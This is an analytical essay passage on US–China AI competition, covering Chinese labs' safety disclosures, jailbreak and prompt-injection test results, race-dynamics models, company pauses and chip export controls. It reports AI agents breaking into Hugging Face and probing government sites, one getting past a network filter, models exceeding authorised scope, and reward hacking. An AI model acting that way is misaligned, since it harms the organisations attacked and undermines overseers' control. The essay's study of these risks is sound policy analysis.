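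The Party sometimes gives way to public pressure. In November 2022, people in several cities protested against the severe COVID-19 restrictions, and the government abandoned them within weeks, though the economy and the spread of the virus also influenced that decision. The police later detained some of the protesters. The government restrains companies fairly often, for example through regulations that have limited how businesses may use facial recognition since June 2025, but it rarely restrains its own security services.

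### What developers have disclosed

Chinese laboratories publish little about the safety of their models. Anthropic says that by 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so a more recent count by somebody else would be useful.

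The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, only nine of which had results by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

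Anthropic's figure of 23 per cent is a share of laboratories, while SemiAnalysis's is a share of releases. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, and since the count went back to 2021, it must have included many models too weak to be dangerous. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American companies, although the leading ones publish safety reports for some of their major models. Companies may also test models without publishing the results. Still, both counts indicate that outsiders usually have to rely on what a Chinese developer says about its own safety, if it says anything.

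Safety promises have not been enough to restrain Chinese developers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the safety commitments made at an international summit in Seoul, though compliance was patchy everywhere. DeepSeek was missing from the second round of a similar Chinese scheme. There have since been some signs of improvement. According to Concordia AI, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance set up a safety department and Moonshot AI took steps to curb the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks.

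The state does run its own tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT's tests have found serious risks but that most of the published results are anonymous. Customers therefore don't know which company has the worst model, though the regulator may.

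### The 94 per cent figure

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, reported that R1-0528, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's safety training. American reference models complied with 8 per cent. Agents built on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions that testers had planted in the material the agents were working on.

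The difference is too large to dismiss, but the test had limits. CAISI ran a downloaded copy of the model on its own servers, so the test did not cover any filters in DeepSeek's own app. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, and DeepSeek has replaced it several times. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which decides whether China may buy American chips. Howard Lutnick, who heads the department, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and that American AI was superior. The department had an interest in publicising the measurements, though that doesn't make them wrong.

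An independent study in April 2026 also found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did, according to Anthropic. Open weights make such failures more serious because anyone can remove the safeguards that do exist. The failures also become more serious as the models get stronger, and Lawfare cites a joint American and British evaluation that put Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 only about six months behind the American frontier.

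None of these results measures loss of control, so the figures of 94 and 8 per cent cannot stand in for p_A and p_B. A jailbreak test shows whether a model obeys people who want to do harm, whereas loss of control would involve a model that disobeys the people entitled to direct it. A perfectly obedient model would score terribly on a jailbreak test and well on a test for loss of control. For the latter, researchers have to look for behaviour such as hiding abilities from testers, acquiring access without permission or resisting correction. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI's models refuse far more malicious requests than DeepSeek's did.

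Evidence on loss of control is thinner and does not clearly favour either country. Colville read the technical papers of Chinese laboratories and found that agents had exploited network access allowed by their test environments and had sometimes crashed internal systems. No paper disclosed an escape from a properly secured environment or an attack on an outsider. All the models engaged in reward hacking, which means finding ways to score highly without doing the task as intended. OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main cause of the Hugging Face attack. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team described it as an inevitable result of training hard towards an imperfect goal.

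Concordia AI monitors both countries' models by the same method. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes a platform that follows 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and scores loss of control separately from cyber, biological and chemical risks. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia has relationships to protect because it works with Chinese institutions, including the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, but it has still published findings unfavorable to the industry.

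### How people in China discuss AI safety

Chinese officials and experts do debate AI safety, but the term has a broader meaning in Chinese. The word *anquan* means both safety and security, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Chinese idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. For the Party, it includes the security of the regime. The leadership of the official working group on AI safety standards reflects both meanings. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, as the group's chair. Zhou wants to anticipate frontier risks. One of his deputies comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

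Concern about catastrophic risk from AI has grown in China. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, described a rapid shift in the views of the country's elite, and in July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. By September 2026, China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, which calls for China and the US to work together on AI safety, notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and a co-founder of Z.ai, Tang Jie, have spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence and the need for safety evaluation.

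CAICT, a government research institute, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in a report summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. It also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes mainly represents China abroad and does not appear to have been designed to test models, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025).

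China has little independent funding for AI safety work, and ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* argues that this shortage holds the work back more than any lack of concern does. China has 539 billionaires, but its charity law puts all charitable work under the Party's leadership, and a graduate who worries about AI is expected to find a "real" job. The government therefore leads the work and largely decides which risks get attention. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found that Chinese media coverage of Western essays on superintelligence is often urgent and accurate, but it tends to avoid the subject of Party control. Chinese writers can discuss the risk of humans losing control of AI much more freely than the question of who should control it.

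In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow frontier AI development, and the official Chinese response made the limits of the government's concern clearer. The government rejected a coordinated slowdown, and the state newspaper *China Daily* published an article calling his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that discussed some of the existential risks and indirectly accused American laboratories of hypocrisy.

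Schaefer thinks that, despite this, China takes the risks seriously and is planning a good deal of regulation, but refuses to accept that its own progress is the problem. Chinese officials can point out that the loudest warnings come from companies ahead of China's. Beijing also has an interest in not slowing down, since doing so now would leave it behind and around 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face are built on Chinese ones. In the United States, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's focus on beating China partly to technology leaders and investors, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his Special Competitive Studies Project. The Trump administration also rejected Amodei's proposal, on the grounds that China was not slowing down.

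## Does a lead for one state buy safety or start a race?

Some people who fear both powerful AI and Chinese dominance want the United States to get well ahead and then use part of its lead to make its systems safe. Their critics expect that trying to get ahead will make everyone hurry. They also doubt that a leader would ever decide it was far enough ahead to stop.

### Two years ahead, six months for safety

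Amodei explained the argument in an interview with ChinaTalk, shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model. If the United States and China were evenly matched, he said, both would have strong economic and military reasons to keep going. Opponents of American safety laws would then be right that China would jump ahead if America slowed down. But if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months making sure its systems were safe and still be 18 months in front.

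A country can gain a lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei expected to need some of both, but he pointed out that speeding up leaves less time to be careful. He preferred export controls because they widen the gap without speeding up development at home, though he acknowledged that the plan might be futile.

A lot depends on the size of the lead. Spending six months would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, half of a one-year lead, and nearly all of the six to seven months by which Epoch AI thinks America is ahead now. The plan therefore relies on Anthropic's claim that a lead of 12 to 24 months is attainable, which is a forecast by a company that wants the policies meant to produce that lead. The leader also has to know how far ahead it is, because a government that believes it is seven months ahead, but may be only four, cannot safely spend six.

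Several American companies also share the lead. If one of them stopped for six months, its American competitors would overtake it long before a Chinese laboratory did. Amodei answered that a single law can bind all the American companies, whereas nobody can impose a law on both the United States and China. No American law yet requires developers to stop, so the plan also needs new legislation.

### A model of the race

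*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up in order to win. Chance sets each team's capability between zero and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

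Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and let Δ be the gap between the best team and the next best. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The runner-up stays out of the contest as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader can afford a safety level of

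s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity (e) at 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Doubling the gap to 0.4 lowers that chance to 60 per cent, which supports Amodei. But halving e has the same effect. If a state widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 by methods that raised e from 0.5 to 0.8, safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.375.

The values in the table come from the model's formulas with µ set to 2, so skill can matter up to twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

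| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. But extra teams reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, because then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

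Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. In this example, two such teams choose complete safety because cutting corners would gain them too little. If they can see that they are close, both have a reason to cut corners. When enmity is low and skill matters little, however, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. The researchers acknowledge that their calculation doesn't account for the possibility that secrecy will prevent rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement.

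The model doesn't fit the present contest well. Only three of the top fifteen AI models in one October ranking were Chinese, so the runner-up is probably another American company, and holding China back would not widen the gap between it and the leader. American companies may mind one another's success less than Washington minds Beijing's, which would make their narrow gap less dangerous, but nobody has measured this. The model also leaves out the possibility that teams steal from each other, attack each other or submit to a common law.

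### Would China let America keep a long lead?

A rival that could see it was losing might act before the leader finished its safety work. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two beliefs that usually motivate a race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. But they deny that a state in such a world could have a comfortable lead.

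A nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the system was ready. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid a serious risk of this. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then the two states would not be in a race. The leader might hide its progress, but its electricity use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away. Or the rival might think it could still win, in which case the race is close and the leader has no spare months for safety work. The rival might also spy on the leader, which would erase the lead if it worked and give the rival more reason to attack if it failed.

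They add that only a very rapid jump in ability could give one state a decisive advantage, because other states would keep up or intervene if progress were slower. Such a jump would also leave the least time to develop methods of control. The months the leader had saved might come too early to be useful.

The argument is strong against a lead that would allow domination, but a lead of several months that threatened nobody's survival would give China much less reason to attack, and could still give the leader time for some safety work. Even for larger leads, the danger of war is uncertain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless, and think politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they expect the danger to rise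 sharply if one state could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, or if a crisis over Taiwan was already under way.

### Does hurrying help safety research?

Some supporters of a race say that safety research needs fast progress, because researchers learn more from advanced systems than from weak ones and advanced systems can do some of the research. By this argument, a country that slowed down would also slow its safety work.

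Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that speed does not help on balance. If racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of systems before developers replace it. Racing also shifts people and chips towards making systems more capable. Much safety research tests systems for danger, which achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a system is dangerous. Other remedies, such as legislation or an agreement with China, depend on social processes that better machine learning cannot speed up much.

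The two philosophers also question whether the leader would gain a decisive advantage. A state whose AI had reached level 30 on some scale of ability might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. To stay 15 levels ahead, the leader would have to keep others from stealing its models. The philosophers put AI companies' security at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, on which only level 5 can stop the most capable states.

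These are better arguments against speeding up than against holding a rival back. A leader that delays its rival could keep each generation of systems in use for longer, which is what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think safety research needs. But their point about theft counts against Amodei's plan, because one theft could wipe out a lead that export controls took years to create.

### Is China racing?

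The usual case for a race also requires that another state is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny this, and do so again in their 2026 paper with Rendall, so the two papers are not independent opinions. In the later paper, Rendall and colleagues warn that America could lose a race, start a war or contribute to a loss of control. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor public signs that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they think American talk of a race could provoke one. They also doubt that Washington is racing consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

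Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, and a country that is short of chips may look relaxed because it cannot go faster. But even if China would like to catch up, it matters whether it would hold back if America held back too. The papers assign different payoffs to this choice. In the table, higher numbers are better for the state that is choosing.

| Outcome for the state choosing | *Against racing to AGI*, after adding the dangers of a race | *The Manhattan Trap* |
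|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

The numbers in *Against racing to AGI* make racing the better choice for a state whatever its rival does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper therefore also needs to argue that diplomacy and deterrence can change what the rival does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a state should race only if it expects its rival to, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. They think that even a state racing alone would risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy, so it would prefer that nobody raced.

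How much trust a state needs before it should hold back depends on the payoffs. With the illustrative payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be above one in two. Katzke and Futerman also describe how distrust could make racing look sensible. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent risk of losing control of their own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build the system.

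### What safety rules cost

Safety may slow developers much less in practice than in the race model. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of rules like California's and New York's. He guessed that a company would spend about $25 million a year on testing for dangerous abilities, and $25 billion to $75 billion on training a model like GPT-6. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity would raise the cost of the rules to perhaps 1 per cent of the cost of training. He added another 1 per cent for the next round of proposals, such as outside audits.

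Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times China's computing power, and that this was worth a lead of one to two years. Safety rules would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 times. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, the rules would shorten the US lead by three to six days.

He was unsure whether the rules would slow America down at all. They push companies to protect their models from hackers, including Chinese spies, and a small rule now might prevent a panicked ban after an accident. He worried more about laws that burden the schools, hospitals and small firms that use AI, because he expected China to compete hardest in putting AI to use.

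Alexander sympathises with the AI safety movement, and his cost estimates are rough guesses. But even if they are ten times too low, America would lose only one or two months. His estimate is a good answer to people who oppose modest rules because of China. It doesn't show that America can safely give up Amodei's six months, which would use up a quarter to a half of the lead Alexander assumed and most of the smaller lead Epoch AI measures.

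### Have the leaders spent their lead on safety?

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

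Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a longer version of this reasoning. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful firms would set the industry's pace and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet. It now commits to some measures regardless of what others do and recommends stricter ones for the whole industry, which it promises to follow only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. A player in a trust dilemma would make the same kind of conditional promise. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

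Anthropic gives critics of the lead-time argument a strong example. It was one of the leading companies in the leading country, and it still decided that it could not risk promising a pause. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. So Anthropic still thinks a lead could make room for caution, but only a bigger lead than it could count on having.

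Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some of their work a few months later, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

- On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.
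- On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- In late September, after another agent had got past a network filter, OpenAI announced a much broader pause in the training and testing of its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.
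- OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the model had not reliably kept to what testers had authorised it to do.

Under the race model, we would expect less caution than this from companies so close together. OpenAI gave up time even as Anthropic released a new flagship, Claude Opus 5.5, in the same week as the September incident. But most of these pauses were for repairs after an accident, and the August ones lasted only weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. Shelving GPT-6.1 comes closest to Amodei's plan, because OpenAI acted on a warning from its own tests before the public had the model. Neither government ordered any of the pauses.

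They do not seem to have ended the United States' lead. Epoch AI's estimate of that lead in late November was still close to the average since 2023. But the estimate used Anthropic's best model, so it is little help in judging how much ground OpenAI lost.

### What happened when Amodei asked for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Earlier, in the ChinaTalk interview, he thought the evidence of danger was nowhere near strong enough to persuade two superpowers to pause, and he told people who wanted a pause to find better evidence. By September 2026, he believed that AI was starting to speed up its own development across the industry.

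Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to accept evaluators too, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Admitting evaluators was the only part of the plan that Anthropic committed to carrying out alone, and a company can do that without slowing down.

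Both governments rejected a coordinated slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In Aschenbrenner's version of the lead-time argument, the United States would "cash in" part of its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed an American government that regarded safety as an important goal, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

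The two governments agreed in late September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. Washington has since tried harder to lengthen its lead through the November rule on remote access to chips. It has not said how long a lead it would need before it could slow down.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that the leading state share its safety methods, which is a smaller step than a slowdown and would not require either government to give up an advantage. The leader can do this because no state gains if its rival loses control of an AI. The United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Amodei said in the ChinaTalk interview that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

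## Which countries have been refused advanced chips, and on what grounds?

None of the main American chip rules requires a buyer's country to be a democracy. Officials first justified the controls by pointing to what the Chinese military might do with advanced chips, and later to the risk that other countries would pass them on. Since 2025, they have also said they want the world to build on American technology. Many supporters nevertheless defend the controls as a way to keep powerful AI in democratic hands, so this section checks whether the licences have followed that principle.

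### From China to about forty countries

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences to sell China advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making equipment. It said that China could use the technology to design weapons, speed up military planning, and monitor and repress its own people. Russia had already lost access to most American technology after it invaded Ukraine that February.

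The first limit covered only chips that were both powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule in October 2023, it gave the same military reasons but removed the connection-speed test, so the rule now covered the H800.

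The revision also covered many more countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 to which chip exports required a licence. Exports to any company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country also required one, wherever the company operated. The Bureau wanted to stop China from getting the chips through third countries.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security reused groups of countries already in its regulations, some of them created to control missile technology, rather than drawing up a new list of untrustworthy governments. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were in the missile group, so they now needed licences for AI chips. The Bureau presumed that it would approve their applications unless the buyer belonged to a company from an embargoed country, and that it would refuse applications from the embargoed countries themselves. Katten's *Commerce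 Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Afghanistan, China, Cuba, Haiti, Iran, Lebanon and North Korea among the embargoed countries.

The Biden administration tightened the controls again in December 2024, adding more than 140 organisations to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, officials openly aimed to limit China's ability to make its own advanced chips, because they thought a self-sufficient industry would help China modernise its military. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* added checks for the factories that make and package chips. TSMC had recently found that components it made for another customer had ended up in Huawei's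 AI processors.

### The three tiers

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, also from January 2025, required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the framework was meant to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The Bureau sorted countries into three tiers.

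- The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
- About 150 other countries each had a default allowance up to the end of 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100 chips.
- China, Russia and the other embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial.

For a large country, 50,000 chips was not many. One American company, xAI, had installed twice that many at a single site in Memphis in 2024. But countries could get more. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the allowance, a government could double it by agreeing to security terms with Washington, and approved data-centre companies could install far more.

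All 18 partners were democracies, but many other democracies were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Brazil. That tier also included Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, and Vietnam, a one-party communist state. Democracy may have been necessary for the top tier, but it was not sufficient. The Bureau looked for partners that shared security interests with the United States and had strong controls against diversion.

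Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. Two days earlier, Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce it, saying it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* adds that the Bureau issued new guidance on diversion at the same time. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that the Bureau reminded exporters a year later that the older controls still applied.

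### Chips for the Gulf

During the Biden years, American officials worried that companies in the Gulf would share technology with China. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, began removing Huawei equipment to reassure them, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024.

Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025 and announced plans for a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, among its most advanced. The department attached security and reporting conditions, and presented the sales as a way to extend American leadership in AI.

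Neither country had become more democratic in the meantime. But G42 had distanced itself from Huawei, and the UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The reasons officials gave in 2022 suggested that the use of AI for repression would be decisive. If it had been, it is hard to see why they would have approved these sales.

### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

The United States also changed its policy on China. In April 2025, the Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 there, a weaker chip designed to comply with the 2023 limits. That summer it agreed to allow the sales, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from them. In December, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

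The January 2026 rule on the H200 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) explains that a supplier could not send China more than half as many chips as it sold for use in the United States, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips bound for China. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) adds that applicants had to identify certain remote users. Because the chips passed through the United States, the government could charge a 25 per cent tariff on them.

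Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He did not claim that China had become less of a military risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, though both are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

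Beijing then refused most of the chips because it wanted Chinese technology companies to use domestic processors. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, but that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

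On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China, without explaining why. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the announcement raised doubts about the future of the arrangement. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, pointed out that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped. Beijing is therefore at least as responsible as Washington for China's lack of a chip that the American government was willing to let it buy.

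### Licences to use a model

The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter required licences before foreigners could use two Anthropic models. The requirement would apply to a hospital in Toronto as well as a ministry in Beijing, so an applicant's government or alliances could matter only when officials decided whether to grant a licence.

Such an order is also hard to test for consistency. The Bureau usually publishes its reasons for a regulation and invites comments, but a letter like this one binds only the company that receives it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that in November the Bureau formally deleted the diffusion framework, including its rule on the weights of closed models. Any further control on who may use a closed American model will therefore probably come through letters, unless Congress or the Bureau writes a new rule.

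### What is in force in December 2026

China still cannot buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200, or anything more advanced. The H200 is still subject to case-by-case review, although Nvidia is not shipping it. Advanced chips now require a licence in about 45 countries, including five that the Bureau added in November.

The Bureau said that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil posed "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to Arab News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Companies with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly. Holland & Knight describe a separate exception to the licence requirement for the UAE when only preapproved organisations take part.

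The November rule's worldwide restriction on data centres covers direct rental to Chinese companies, and a supplier may also need a licence if a data centre's non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company. If the data centre will not say who its customers are, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. Existing data centres have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get any licences they need. Public comments on the rule are due by 19 January, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

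The Bureau also reinterpreted its 2023 rule. It now says the words "for an entity" always covered cases where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre's chips, and it has told exporters who read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. The narrower reading was consistent with the Bureau's earlier advice on rented computing.

On 23 November, the Commerce Department put seven companies in Southeast Asia on the Entity List, which does not require a criminal conviction. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

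The scandal explains the timing of the November rule better than its content, since the House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access. It also strengthened support for three further bills. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last of the committee leaders whose consent was needed agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill.

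- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips. Lau and colleagues describe a version with a permanent ban.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips after export.
- The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chip-making equipment and then extend American controls to foreign suppliers. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China.

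None of them is law yet, but they have a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

### What best predicts a country's treatment?

The table compares six countries. Poland is a more useful European example than Germany or France because it had only a limited chip allowance under the diffusion framework, despite belonging to NATO.

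| Country | Regime type | Relationship with Washington | Tier in January 2025 | Treatment in December 2026 | Main stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | One-party state | Rival | Third | Best chips barred; H200 case by case | Military use; surveillance |
| Saudi Arabia | Absolute monarchy | Security partner | Second | Licence needed; large purchases approved | Diversion; later, American AI leadership |
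| UAE | Federation of monarchies | Security partner | Second | Licence needed, with an exception for preapproved organisations | Diversion; later, American AI leadership |
| India | Democracy with declining freedoms | Partner without a defence treaty | Second | No country-wide licence requirement | None now |
| Poland | Democracy | NATO ally | Second | No country-wide licence requirement | None now |
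| Brazil | Democracy | Formally a "major non-NATO ally", but also a member of the BRICS group with China | Second | Licence needed since November, except for American companies | Diversion |

Regime type only partly explains which countries need licences. All three autocracies need them and two of the three democracies do not, but regime type cannot explain why Brazil needs a licence and India does not, or why the UAE can buy chips that China cannot. Vietnam is stronger evidence that regime type is not decisive. Like China, it has a ruling communist party that tolerates no opposition, yet the Bureau put it in the middle tier with Poland.

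Alignment with Washington explains the restrictions better, if alignment means more than a formal alliance. The 18 partners in the top tier were close friends of the United States, and the UAE's prospects improved after its leading AI company moved away from Huawei. But Poland was left out of the top tier even though its troops fought beside American ones in Iraq and Afghanistan. Israel is also one of Washington's closest military partners, yet under the November rule, Israeli companies that design advanced chips cannot qualify for the easier treatment open to designers from many other friendly countries.

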